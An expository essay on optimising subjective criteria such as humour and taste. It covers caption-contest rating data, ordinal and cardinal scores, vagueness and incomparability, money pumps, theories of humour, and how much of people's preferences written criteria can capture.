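# Optimising for humour, taste and social judgement

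## What optimising a subjective criterion involves

Optimisation is the search for the best option in a set. It requires a set of options, a ranking that determines which of any two is better, and a way to search for the best one. For example, an engineer may want the lightest beam that will carry a given load. The options are the beams strong enough to carry it, ranked by weight, and the engineer finds the lightest by calculation. The engineer does not need anyone's opinion to compare two beams, because they can be weighed.

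People also try to optimise jokes, recipes, pictures, paragraphs and tactful replies. The set and the search look much the same as before, but the order is harder to establish. No instrument can measure which of two jokes is funnier, so the verdicts have to come from people. People disagree, and their words for what they like ("funny", "tasteful", "polite") have no precise boundaries. A *judge* is anyone whose verdict is used as data, whether a professional editor or one member of a crowd.

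### The caption contest

The New Yorker has run an unusually well-documented attempt at this since 2005. Every week it publishes a cartoon without a caption and invites readers to write one. *Humor in AI* (Zhang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure and provides a dataset of eight years of results. An average contest draws about 6,000 captions. The magazine's staff first remove those that are offensive, contain personal information or make no joke. Visitors to a website then rate the rest as "unfunny", "somewhat funny" or "funny", for one, two or three points (WPR, *How a UW-Madison professor's algorithm helps find The New Yorker's cartoon caption*). An algorithm shows the better-scoring captions more often.

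The editors then choose three finalists, and readers vote for the winner, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Bob Mankoff, while he was the magazine's cartoon editor, said of the crowd's ranking, "We don't strictly use it, but combine it with what we like" (Palm Beach ArtsPaper, *New Yorker cartoon editor offers caption contest before Boca festival*). The winner used to get a signed print of the cartoon but now gets nothing, according to Attempted Bloggery's *Annals of Captioning* (2026). Its author became a finalist after entering weekly for twelve and a half years.

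The dataset covers 365 contests, more than 2.2 million captions and 284,183,913 ratings, or close to 780,000 ratings per contest. The average rating is 1.214, barely above "unfunny". Even the ten best captions in a contest average 1.824, which is short of "somewhat funny". So the contest is a search for a few good captions among many failures, and small differences near the top of the ranking decide the outcome.

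### From an order to a score

Computers search more easily with numbers than with verdicts, so the usual next step is an *objective function*: a rule that gives every option a number, so that the best option is the one with the highest number. Whether such a rule exists depends on the order. Write A ≼ B for "B is at least as good as A". The order is *complete* if, for any two options, A ≼ B or B ≼ A (both hold when the two tie). It is *transitive* if A ≼ B and B ≼ C together guarantee A ≼ C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states the basic result: for a finite set of options, there is a function u with

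u(A) ≤ u(B) exactly when A ≼ B

if, and only if, the order is complete and transitive. The idea is simple enough. Under those two conditions the options line up in a row, with ties sharing a place and no loops or gaps, and one can number the places. Both conditions can fail for jokes and pictures, for instance if two of them are *incomparable*, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good either.

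A score of this sort is *ordinal*, meaning that it records only order. Three captions scored 1, 2 and 3 could just as well be scored 1, 2 and 500. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants a single judge's top caption, but it matters to anyone who averages the scores. Suppose a hundred visitors rate two captions. Half rate the first "funny" and half rate it "unfunny", while everyone rates the second "somewhat funny". If "unfunny", "somewhat funny" and "funny" get one, two and three points, both captions average 2. If "funny" got four points instead, the first caption would win by 2.5 to 2, and if it got two and a half, the first caption would lose by 1.75 to 2. The three answers stay in the same order under all these scorings, but which caption comes out ahead depends on the points assigned.

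An average makes sense only if the distances between scores mean something. Such scores are called *cardinal*. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to measure these distances with lotteries, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains using holidays. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. They can have either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the odds are adjusted until they don't mind which. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, and they value a lottery at the average of its prizes weighted by their chances, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on the scale. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets ¼ · 0 + ¾ · 1 = ¾. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok gets 4. The zero point and the size of the unit are still arbitrary,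 as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the ratios between distances are fixed.

Caption voters are not offered such lotteries, so the equal spacing of one, two and three points is a convention. It may be a good one, but nobody has derived it from the voters' preferences. Even cardinal scores cannot be compared between people. Two travellers could give the three cities identical numbers although one would love to visit Cardiff and the other only finds it the least bad of the three. Averaging votes in a contest assumes that one reader's "funny" is the same size as another's, which no amount of rating data can establish.

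### Vague, subjective, contextual, or just hard to measure

Contest 895 showed lost and worried-looking aliens in a shopping mall. Zhang and colleagues report that the editors picked "Oh sure, now you look at a map." Several quite different obstacles can make it hard to say whether that line is funny, and discussions of taste tend to conflate them.

One is that "funny" is *vague*, meaning that it has borderline cases, where nothing settles whether it applies or which option has more of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a man 1.8 metres tall, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and measuring him more precisely would not settle the question. Similarly, a reader who smiles faintly at the map caption may know exactly how amused they are, and there may still be no answer to whether that much amusement makes the caption funny. This does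 limited harm to optimisation, because finding the funniest caption requires judging which captions are funnier than others, not which ones are funny. One can likewise find the tallest person in a room without deciding who counts as tall. Vagueness does serious harm only where the comparison itself has borderline cases, as it may when one caption is cleverer and another sillier.

A criterion is *subjective* when its verdicts depend on the response of some judge or group of judges. The linguist Kennedy (2012) distinguishes this from vagueness in *Two Kinds of Subjectivity*. Two people who know Carla's height can disagree about whether she is tall without either being wrong, but if they disagree about whether she is taller than David, one of them is mistaken. With taste, even a comparison can leave room for both views. If one person finds the tripe tastier than the haggis and another finds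 the reverse, neither need be wrong. Philosophers call this *faultless disagreement*. "Funnier" appears to behave like "tastier". If so, there is no *ground truth* about which caption is funnier, meaning no correct answer independent of the judges against which to check them. There can still be a fact about which caption a given group of readers finds funnier, once somebody has specified the group.

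Some philosophers deny that "funny" is subjective in this sense. Doerfler (2012), in *A Comedy of Errors*, defends the view that what is funny does not vary with anyone's sense of humour, and argues that wide disagreement about what is funny is not a decisive objection. Patridge and Jordan (2017), in *Fitting Attitude Theory and the Normativity of Jokes*, take an intermediate position, on which a joke is funny if it gives sufficient reason, of the right kind, for amusement. A comedian who demands a laugh at gunpoint gives the listener a reason to be amused, but one of the wrong kind. Reasons of the right kind permit amusement without requiring it, so a reader can fail to be amused by the map caption without making a mistake, but may well be mistaken in saying that it contains no joke.

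This dispute changes little about how to collect data for an objective function, since every side would start by asking people, but it matters when two judges disagree. If Doerfler is right, it makes sense to ask which judge is wrong and to give the more reliable one more weight. If the criterion is subjective, the developer has to choose whose response to optimise for, and that choice depends on the purpose of the score rather than on which judge is more accurate.

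The verdict can also change with the *context*, even when the judge and the joke stay the same. Without the aliens, the map caption is just something people say in cars. Patridge and Jordan describe philosophers in a bar after a day of conference talks, trading knock-knock jokes they would admit are bad and laughing anyway. Some philosophers conclude that jokes themselves are never funny, only particular tellings of them. Fixing the context makes it part of the option being judged, which becomes a caption under this cartoon, on this page, for these readers. The New Yorker contest does this by design, which makes it an easier case than a joke at a funeral. Fixing the context does not remove vagueness, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "tall for an eighteenth-century French man" still has borderline cases.

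Finally, a criterion may be *merely hard to measure*. A definite share of the magazine's readers would mark the map caption "funny", but nobody knows it exactly because only some readers vote. More votes from a fair sample bring the estimate closer. In the contest data, the top 5% of captions receive 821 ratings on average and the bottom half about 85. On a scale from 1 to 3, with independent raters, the standard error of an average (its typical distance from the true value) is then at most about 0.035 points for a caption with 821 ratings and 0.11 for one with 85. More ratings reduce this error, but they do not settle whether a faint smile is enough, whose amusement should count, or how guests at a dinner party would react to the caption. A wide spread of ratings can come from any of these sources, and it is often impossible to tell which from the ratings alone.

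### Three ways to supply the order

Some people would state the criterion formally, either as a program or as a *rubric*, a written list of criteria against which an option is scored. Anyone can inspect a written criterion, argue with it and apply it to a new joke without convening a panel. Its defenders have to show that it agrees with judges on options that weren't used to write it, and that whatever it leaves out is noise. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared what programs can check, what criteria in words can add, and what a model learns when it trains directly on texts and people's verdicts. Articulated criteria accounted for about 85% of the signal that the comparison could recover in upvotes on r/Jokes, a joke forum on Reddit. This gives the defenders some support, but if the remaining 15% is what separates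 an excellent joke from a competent one, a rubric could predict most verdicts and still fail at optimisation, which depends on identifying the best options.

Others would skip the definition and learn the order from judges' verdicts, which they use to train a *preference model* that scores new options. Zhang and colleagues did this with the contest, using pairs of captions whose average ratings lay far apart. This approach can learn a *tacit criterion*, a standard that people apply in their verdicts but cannot fully put into words. For it to work, the judges must be the right ones, and they must agree enough for there to be a pattern to learn. The model must also predict verdicts on options it has never seen, and keep doing so when a search looks for the highest-scoring options. Mankoff, whom the paper quotes, doubts that even people can predict infallibly what will be funny, since jokes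 sometimes fall flat.

The remaining position is that criteria like these are irreducibly contextual, so no ranking of jokes, whether learned or made from a rubric, captures what people respond to. Its defenders have in mind cases like the bar after the conference. andreiski's *AI working within norms, AI working on norms* adds another case, arguing that literature has standards but that people revise them by argument, as feminist critics did when they made the case for women writers whom the canon had left out. A score fitted to the old canon would have treated one side of an unsettled dispute as the standard. John Broome has a general reply to such cases, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: if the circumstances change how someone sees an option, the description of the option should include them. The contextualist therefore has to show not only that context matters, but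 that the relevant circumstances are too many, or change too quickly, to list or sample, and that scores which work in one setting fail in the next. That is partly an empirical claim, and a model that kept predicting people's verdicts in unfamiliar settings would count heavily against it.

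## Whether there is a single order to optimise

A joke that gets a good laugh is still funny with one needless word added before the punchline. If more are added one at a time, no single word seems enough to make the joke unfunny, yet after two hundred of them nobody laughs. Philosophers call a series like this a *sorites*, from the Greek for a heap, because the original puzzle removed grains from a heap of sand one at a time. If one extra word never makes the difference, even the last version is funny, which is absurd.

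A common treatment of the puzzle, *supervaluation*, considers all the precise meanings, or *sharpenings*, that the vague word could reasonably have. One sharpening of "funny" draws the line after the fortieth extra word, another after the forty-first. A statement is definitely true if it is true under every sharpening. So it is definitely true that the joke stops being funny somewhere, although there is no particular word at which it definitely stops.

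As with height, this does not disturb the ranking. If every extra word does a little harm, an optimiser picks the version without padding. The problem arises when the jokes are of different kinds. Suppose the padded joke is a pun and we compare it with a gentle story about someone's grandmother. The clean pun may be clearly funnier than the story, and the pun with two hundred extra words clearly less funny, but for some versions in between it is hard to say. John Broome, in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection *Value Incommensurability* (2022), illustrates this by comparing a reddish orange with a range of colours from pure red to bluish purple. The colours in the range are perfectly ordered by redness, but there is no sharp point at which they stop being redder than the orange.

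### The small-improvement argument

The *small-improvement argument* is meant to rule out a tie between the two jokes anywhere in that middle stretch. Let A be a version of the pun from the middle stretch, B the story, and A+ the same as A but with a slightly better last word.

1. Neither A nor B is funnier than the other.
2. A+ is funnier than A.
3. A+ is not funnier than B.

If A and B were equally funny, anything funnier than A would also be funnier than B, so A+ would be funnier than B. That contradicts premise 3, so A and B are not equally funny. By premise 1, neither is funnier than the other. If those are the only three ways two jokes can compare, the order is incomplete.

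According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Leonard Savage hinted at the argument in 1954 and Duncan Luce published a version in 1958, which he credited to Howard Raiffa, all before the argument had its current name. The standard example, from Joseph Raz, compares a career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist. Derek Parfit's example, which is closer to questions of taste, has two poets and a novelist competing for a literary prize. Neither the first poet nor the novelist is worse than the other. The second poet is slightly better than the first, but is not necessarily better than the novelist.

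All three premises rest on intuitions about the cases. Collecting ratings does not test them, because the average ratings of A, B and A+ are numbers, and numbers can always be ordered, even if the judges would have answered "neither" had that been an option.

### Incomparability, parity, vagueness or ignorance

Raz accepts the conclusion and holds that A and B are incomparable. Ruth Chang thinks they may still be comparable. Her *chaining argument*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, uses Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and their work is so different that calling them exactly equal seems wrong too. Chang then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. Chang holds that a small difference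 along one dimension cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart is comparable with everyone in the series, including Michelangelo. Since none of the three usual relations holds between the two, there must be a fourth, which Chang calls being *on a par*.

*Heaps and Chains* (Elson 2014) argues that the chaining argument exploits the vagueness of "is comparable with". Chang anticipated this objection and argued that the phrase is not vague, but Elson finds that defence unsuccessful. If Elson is right, the chaining argument deserves no more trust than the padded joke argument, which purports to prove that two hundred needless words leave a joke as funny as ever. Parity could still exist, but it would need other support.

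Broome thinks vagueness explains the whole phenomenon. On this view, "A is funnier than B" is true on some ways of making "funnier" precise and false on others, and improving A slightly, to A+, changes the verdict on only a few of them. A is always better than, worse than or equal to B, but it is indeterminate which. *The small improvement argument* (2008) turns this into an objection to Raz. It says the argument does not distinguish incomparability from a vague "better than", since a judge who declines to call A+ funnier than B has not established that it isn't.

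Broome's original case for this view relied on a *collapsing principle*. Suppose it is definitely false that A is funnier than B, but not definitely false that B is funnier than A. B then seems to be ahead, and according to the principle, B is definitely funnier. Now suppose there is a zone of jokes that are definitely not funnier than B, less funny than B, or equally funny. The zone would have vague boundaries, but the principle makes every joke on a boundary definitely funnier or definitely less funny than B, so the boundaries would be sharp. Since vagueness is undeniable, there can be no such zone if the principle is right.

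Elson found a counterexample, which Broome accepts. Elson prefers any large country to any country that isn't large as a holiday destination, and otherwise has no preference about size. Ireland is definitely not large and France is a borderline case, so Ireland is definitely not the better destination, while France may be. The principle then implies that France is definitely better, but that would be true only if France were definitely large.

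Broome now puts more weight on gradation. As a pun improves step by step, from clearly worse than the story to clearly better, its standing against the story should rise with each step. Vagueness accounts for this rise, because each improvement makes the pun better than the story under more sharpenings. In a zone where the pun is definitely not better and definitely not worse, its standing seems not to change. Broome calls this evidence inconclusive. Chang questions whether such smooth series exist, since a small change can introduce a new kind of merit. This worry seems fair for jokes, where changing one word can create a double meaning.

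Chang's main objection is that stipulating an answer settles a vague case but leaves a hard comparison open. If it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, we can stipulate that he is, and that settles the matter. But if a teacher cannot say which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful and stipulates that it is Timmy's rather than Tommy's, the question of how they compare is still open. Chang concludes that it was never a question about where to draw a line. Defenders of vagueness have replied that the remaining doubt comes from high stakes, or from knowing that other sensible people would have stipulated differently. Chang chose finger paintings because so little is at stake, and says that the comparison itself remains open, whatever anyone feels about it. The objection has some force for jokes too. A magazine could rule that surprise counts for 60% of funniness,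 and readers would still argue about which caption was funnier. But they might also still argue about who is bald, and anyone who sees no difference between the two arguments has little reason to add a fourth relation. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, defends the vagueness view without the collapsing principle, arguing that vagueness explains most of the puzzling features. One can also accept both vagueness and incommensurability, as Rabinowicz (2009) does in *Incommensurability and vagueness* by adding vagueness to a formal model that allows several kinds of incommensurability.

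The simplest explanation is that one joke is funnier or they tie exactly, but we cannot tell which. Some philosophers reach a similar view from how comparatives work in language, arguing that of any two things, one must be at least as tall, or as funny, as the other. Chang finds it hard to believe that there is always a precise truth about whether one more dollar of salary makes one career better than a very different one. A defender can reply that it is just as hard to believe that baldness begins at an exact number of hairs, yet some philosophers accept this because the alternatives require changes to ordinary logic.

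Ignorance is most convincing as an explanation for our failure to rank A and B when the question is only how many of a magazine's readers prefer A to B. But a single reader's indecision between A and B does not come from a lack of information about the other readers. Studying the alternatives longer or asking experts does not help, as Andersson and Herlitz remark about whether music is a higher art than sculpture.

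### What can still be optimised

An incomplete order rules out a single objective function that captures it, but much of the mathematics survives. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a counterpart to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory that does not assume that people can compare every pair of options. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that, under the other standard axioms and a technical condition on the set of prizes, a *set* of utility functions can represent such preferences. Write U for the set and E[u(X)] for the average utility of a lottery X under the function u. Then

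A ≼ B exactly when E[u(A)] ≤ E[u(B)] for every u in U.

If the functions disagree, neither option is at least as good as the other. Readers who favour vagueness can treat each function as a sharpening. The same formula suits someone who believes in real gaps, because it records which options the order leaves unranked without explaining why. Nau's *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* covers a related setting, where probabilities also come from preferences, and shows that dropping completeness likewise leaves a convex set of expected utilities. Any mixture of two members of a convex set also belongs to the set.

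For a concrete case, suppose an editor scores jokes on surprise and warmth. The editor cannot say exactly how much each matters but is sure that surprise deserves a weight w of between 0.3 and 0.7, with the rest going to warmth. Each admissible weight gives one objective function:

score = w · surprise + (1 − w) · warmth

| Joke | Surprise, warmth | Score at w = 0.3 | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 0.7 |
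|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 3 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| B | 3, 9 | 7.2 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| C | 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| A+ | 9.2, 3.2 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| D | 5.5, 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Of the first three jokes, C loses to both A and B under every admissible weight, so the editor can discard it. Comparing the two qualities separately would not have ruled C out, since it is warmer than A and more surprising than B. A beats B when w is above 0.5 and loses when it is below, so the editor keeps both.

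Improving A to A+ raises its score by 0.2 at every weight, so A+ definitely beats A. But A+ beats B only when w is above about 0.483, so neither the surprising joke nor the warm one is definitely better. This illustrates the small-improvement argument. It also shows Broome's gradation, because A+ wins at every weight at which A won and at a few more. A larger improvement would settle the choice, since a joke with 9 for surprise and 6.5 for warmth beats B at every weight from 0.3 to 0.7. A firmer view about the weights would also settle it, because an editor who became sure that surprise matters more than warmth could drop B.

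Summarising each joke by its range of scores would be a mistake, because it hides that A+ scores higher than A at every weight. A ranges from 4.8 to 7.2 and A+ from 5.0 to 7.4, so the ranges overlap. The set of functions keeps this information because it compares jokes weight by weight. Chang objects to intervals of value for a different reason, arguing in *Parity, interval value, and choice* (2005), with a mathematical proof, that they cannot represent parity.

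Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, calls an option *optimal* if it is at least as good as every other, and *maximal* if no other is better. Among A, B and C, no joke is optimal, but A and B are both maximal. A finite set of options always has a maximal member as long as "better than" has no cycles, so an optimiser looking for maximal options will find at least one.

Sen argues that choosing a maximal option is a perfectly reasoned way to end a deliberation. Buridan's ass starved between two haystacks because it could not work out which was better, although choosing either would have been better than starving. Sen also separates *tentative* incompleteness, which more information or reflection might remove, from *assertive* incompleteness, which remains when the reasoning is finished. This distinction matters to an editor deciding whether to pay for another round of votes. Chang disagrees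 with Sen about cases of real incomparability, holding that a choice is justified only if some positive relation, such as parity, holds between the options. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) is closer to Sen, concluding that small-improvement arguments need not reveal any problem for rational choice, and arguably do so only if the order is complete. In the case of the jokes, someone who insisted on completeness would have to call A and B a tie, and B and A+ a tie as well, although A+ beats A.

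A joke can be maximal without coming first at any weight, though. Joke D scores 5.5 whatever the weight. A falls below that at w = 0.3 and B falls below it at w = 0.7, so neither definitely beats D, and D is maximal. But at every weight either A or B scores at least 6, so D never comes first. A cautious editor might publish D for its steady score, while an editor who wants a joke that is best on some defensible view would reject it. The range of weights alone does not determine which policy is better.

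### Fuzzy goals

A rival approach builds the vagueness into the objective. In *Decision-Making in a Fuzzy Environment*, Bellman and Zadeh (1970) consider goals and constraints without sharp boundaries, such as the demand that a cost should not be "substantially higher" than some figure. They treat each one as a *fuzzy set*, to which an option can belong to any degree from 0 to 1. They define a decision as the intersection of all these sets, and the best option is the one that belongs to the intersection to the highest degree. That degree is usually the lowest of the option's degrees in the separate sets, so a joke would be scored by its weakest quality.

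Dividing the editor's scores by ten turns them into degrees. A is surprising to degree 0.9 and warm to degree 0.3, so its overall degree is the lower of the two, 0.3. B also gets 0.3. C gets 0.4 and beats them both, although it lost to them under every weighting. Under the minimum rule, no amount of surprise can make up for a lack of warmth, whereas under the weighted sum each can make up for the other. The minimum may be the better rule for a wedding speech, but in a caption contest it would rank jokes with no serious weakness above jokes that some people love.

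The common objection is that the degrees are more precise than anything the editor knows. It is unclear, for example, why a warmth score of 3 should mean "warm to degree 0.3". Suppose warmth scores of 3, 4 and 9 meant degrees of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 instead, while the degrees for surprise stayed as they were. The jokes would stand in the same order on each quality, but A would now get 0.5 overall and win. Still, the rule doesn't need exact degrees. Stretching both scales in the same way never changes the winner, because minima and maxima depend only on order. But the editor must be able to say whether a joke is more surprising than it is warm, and even that is a strange question.

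Degrees of truth work less well as an account of what vagueness is. If "A is funnier than B" and "B is funnier than A" are each true to degree 0.5, the minimum rule makes their conjunction half true, even though A and B cannot each be funnier than the other. Under supervaluation, the conjunction is false on every sharpening. Chang notes that philosophers have widely rejected degree theories because they lose truths of this kind. The minimum rule may still be useful for search, and some proposals deliberately keep a utility fuzzy to limit over-optimisation. However, the rule's output depends on numbers that the meaning of the vague word does not determine.

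### Money pumps

The standard argument for a complete order is that someone whose order has gaps can lose money. A *money pump* is a series of trades, each acceptable to the person making it, that leaves them worse off for certain. The classic example is someone whose preferences run in a circle, as a majority's can, and who pays a little for each trade around it. Someone with an incomplete order can also lose out. Suppose the editor holds A+ and accepts any swap for a joke that isn't definitely worse. The editor swaps A+ for B, then B for A, and ends up with a joke that is worse than A+ at every weight. A computer search that replaces its current best whenever a new candidate is "not worse" can move to worse and worse candidates in the same way.

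On Broome's view, swapping A+ for B was a mistake if w is above 0.483, and swapping B for A was a mistake if w is below 0.5. Every admissible weight meets at least one of these conditions, so the editor definitely made a mistake, even if nothing settles which swap it was. Chang thinks such sequences can be rational. People choose a career, change direction and sometimes end up with a worse version of what they first turned down, and she regards the freedom to do this as part of what hard choices are for. Her view may hold for human lives, but a caption search has no life to redirect, so Broome's verdict suits it better.

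The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports further replies. One is that constantly switching careers defeats the purpose of having one, since a career needs sustained commitment to go well. This applies more to lawyers and clarinettists than to editors, who can change a caption up to the last minute without losing anything. A more general remedy is a policy of never accepting an option definitely worse than one already given up. The editor may then swap A+ for B but must refuse A afterwards, which blocks the money pump while leaving the gaps in the order.

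Defenders of completeness have a longer scheme that challenges this policy. The editor owns joke A and receives up to four offers in turn, stopping once one is accepted. The offers are to pay £1 and keep A, pay £2 and keep A, swap A for B for free, or swap A for B and pay £1. An editor who refuses all four keeps A for nothing. Suppose that a pound or two never settles the choice between A and B, and that the editor is cautious, avoiding any path that might end worse than the present offer and cannot end better. The editor might accept or refuse the last offer, so it is safer to take B for free at the third than to risk paying £1 for it. The second offer is then a choice between A less £2 and B, and again the editor might go either way. Refusing the first offer therefore risks losing £2, with no prospect of anything definitely better than A less £1, so the cautious editor pays £1 to keep a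 joke they already owned.

But the editor could refuse four times. The scheme works only if the editor guards against their own later choices, and if the rational choice at each step depends only on what lies ahead, not on what has been turned down. *There are no coherence theorems*, which discusses whether advanced artificial agents must have complete preferences, argues more generally that money-pump arguments are not theorems and depend on substantive assumptions that may be false. An editor or program that keeps a record of rejected options does not satisfy the assumption about looking only ahead.

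As the record of rejected options grows, it rules out more later choices, and the editor's behaviour looks more and more like that of someone with a complete order. But that apparent order depends partly on the sequence in which the jokes arrived. If two editors use the same range of weights and replace a joke only when the new one is definitely better, the one who sees A+ first will keep it when B arrives, and the one who sees B first will keep B.

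## How much of the criterion can be written down

The editor who scored jokes on surprise and warmth was unsure only about how to weight them. Someone still has to establish that surprise and warmth are what matters, and work out how to measure them in a joke. Several philosophers have denied that anyone could do this for matters of taste.

### The case that taste has no rules

Immanuel Kant set out the difficulty in 1790 as an *antinomy*, a pair of claims that both seem true and seem to contradict each other. The first claim is that judgements of taste do not rest on concepts, because if they did, people could settle them by proof. Kant describes a listener who is unmoved by a poem. Friends can quote famous critics and show that the poem follows all their rules, but the listener will decide that the rules are wrong, or don't fit this poem, before agreeing that it is beautiful. The second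 claim is that judgements of taste must rest on concepts, because otherwise it would make no sense to argue about them. People who call a poem beautiful expect others to agree, which they don't expect when they say they like a certain wine.

Kant's solution is that judgements of taste rest on an indeterminate concept, which nobody can use to prove anything about a particular poem. He traced this concept to something beyond all possible experience, a step that few philosophers now accept. But editors will recognise what he was trying to explain, which is that a reader can be wrong about a poem even though no checklist can prove it. It is less clear that this applies to jokes, because Kant counted joking among the agreeable arts, where people may keep their own tastes, as they do with wine.

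In 1959 the British philosopher Frank Sibley argued more specifically that no list of plain features is ever enough to guarantee an aesthetic quality. Anyone with normal eyes and ears can notice plain features such as pale colours or a regular metre, but it takes some taste to notice aesthetic qualities such as delicacy or grace. These qualities depend on the plainer features, since changing one line of a drawing can ruin its grace. But a vase can have the pale colours and thin curves typical of delicate vases and still be insipid.

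No list of features can establish that something is "delicate", because a person can accept the whole list and still sensibly deny the conclusion. This problem is different from vagueness. "Intelligent" is vague, but someone who accepts that a person learns fast, remembers well and solves hard problems, and still denies that the person is intelligent, has not understood the word. For words like "delicate", rules can only exclude things. For example, a painting entirely in pale pastels cannot be garish. "Funny" seems to work the same way. Two readers can agree that a caption is short, refers to the picture and ends on a word with two meanings, and still disagree about whether it is funny.

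Sibley's argument is about what follows from the meaning of a word, but an optimiser only needs to predict verdicts. Sibley allowed that a person with no taste could often say the right thing by watching others shrewdly and working out some generalisations. But a slight change to the object could upset the calculation without warning. This is a much bigger problem for an optimiser, which makes slight changes all the time, than for someone sorting existing jokes.

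### Theories of humour as candidate rules

Kant denied that beauty has rules, but he had a formula for laughter, which he thought came from a strained expectation suddenly turning into nothing. Many people read this as an early version of *incongruity theory*. *Who's Laughing Now?* (Loakman, Thorne and Lin, 2025), a survey of computational humour, describes humour under that theory as the perception of something that conflicts with established patterns and expectations. Other old theories trace laughter to feeling superior or to a release of psychological energy. Superiority and release are hard to turn into features of a text, so programs built on a theory mostly use incongruity or broken norms.

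Incongruity alone is too weak a criterion, since a random word at the end of a sentence is unexpected without being funny. Many versions of the theory therefore require a *resolution*, some way for the surprising part to make sense after all. The linguist Victor Raskin made this more exact in 1985 with the idea of *script opposition*. A script is what people know about a familiar kind of situation, such as a visit to the doctor. On Raskin's account, a text is a joke if it fits, at least in part, two opposed scripts. In the standard example, a patient with a bad chest asks in a whisper whether the doctor is at home. The doctor's young wife whispers back that he isn't, and tells the patient to come right in. Her reply makes no sense as part of a medical visit, so the listener has to switch to the script for a love affair.

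The map caption from The New Yorker's contest 895 fits both theories, since the line belongs to a couple's quarrel in a car while the cartoon shows lost aliens. A rival caption such as "I told you to turn left at Saturn" would have the same two scripts and the same opposition, and neither theory gives any way to tell which caption is funnier. The theories are meant to separate jokes from other texts, but they can fail at that too. Loakman and colleagues describe "lazy" puns by language models, such as "The sailor's pay was docked after he struggled to dock on time". The sentence spells out both meanings of "dock", so there is no surprise. They also describe a system whose developers rewarded it for sentences that supported two meanings of a word. It tended to produce generic sentences that were ambiguous but not good puns.

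*Benign violation theory* holds that a situation is funny when it both breaks a norm and is harmless. It predicts that a serious mishap will become funnier with time, as it grows less threatening, and that a trivial one will become less funny, because it soon stops feeling wrong. The psychologist Peter McGraw and colleagues found this pattern in 2012 when they compared being hit by a car with stubbing a toe. They could test the theory because they chose how long ago the mishap took place, independently of whether anyone laughed. With a new joke, nobody knows in advance how harmless a given audience will find it. If laughter is the only evidence that the violation was benign, the theory can only describe the joke afterwards.

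Some features that researchers can state in advance predict how funny people find a joke. Oxford University's *What makes us laugh?* describes a study in which Robin Dunbar and colleagues had 55 students rate 65 jokes from one to four. Jokes got higher ratings if listeners had to track more layers of who thinks what about whom, up to about five layers, after which people could no longer follow. The jokes came from an online list of the 101 funniest of all time, so the result covers only jokes that somebody already thought good. In a 2016 study, Justine Kao, Roger Levy and Noah Goodman measured how far different words in a sentence support its different meanings, and found that this measure separated exceptionally funny puns from mediocre ones. Theories of humour are therefore a useful source of criteria, but these studies don't show how much of people's verdicts the criteria account for.

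### Knowing more than one can tell

The philosopher Michael Polanyi thought that no list of criteria would cover everything, because "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people recognise a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say how. The sociologist Harry Collins separates bodily knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, from *collective tacit knowledge*, which belongs to a social group and is learned by taking part in its life. An editor's sense of which jokes readers are tired of this year would be collective.

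More written rules do not always reduce disagreement. Spangher and colleagues cite research on food-safety inspectors who disagreed 60% of the time when they applied the same written code to identical conditions. The disagreement fell when inspectors reviewed one another's work, but not when they got more rules.

Someone else may be able to state a criterion that a judge cannot. Most native English speakers put "big" before "red" without knowing there is a rule, but a linguist can write the rule down. Polanyi's observation is about the people who have the skill. An optimiser can use criteria that another person, or a program, works out by studying their verdicts.

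### Three predictors

Spangher and colleagues attempted roughly this. They collected 2.8 million texts from seven fields, including humour, fiction, academic papers, mathematics and software, along with the upvotes, prizes, acceptances and moderator removals the texts had already received. From these they built 42 prediction tasks, such as telling jokes with many upvotes on r/Jokes from jokes with few. They count 317 million judgements, but only 16 million are individual decisions, reviews or votes, and the rest are totals of votes and engagement.

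For each task they compared three predictors, each with access to more than the one before. The simplest uses only programs. One program for judging a story's plot measures the story's length, counts its paragraphs, and checks whether words ending in "-ed" or "-ing" stay frequent after the opening third. Most of the programs are this superficial. Of 940 program features they audited, 918 were statistics of the text, and only 17, all for software, tested a definite property such as whether the code passes its tests.

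The next predictor adds written criteria. A model judge scores each text on one criterion at a time as 1, 0.5, 0 or "not applicable", and another model learns how much weight to give each answer. Finally, the *full model* is a language model trained directly on the texts and the verdicts, with or without the criterion scores, whichever works better.

The measure of success is the AUC, which is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen text that people did not prefer. Guessing gives 0.5. The authors treat whatever the full model achieves above 0.5 as the recoverable signal, and ask how much of it the written criteria carry:

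share = (AUC with written criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of full model − 0.5)

For upvotes on r/Jokes, this ratio is (0.721 − 0.5) / (0.760 − 0.5), or 85%. The remaining 15% is the *articulability gap*. Programs alone reach 0.634, which is about half of the recoverable signal. The difference between that score and the written criteria's 0.721 is the *verifiability gap*, which covers what people can put into words but a program cannot check.

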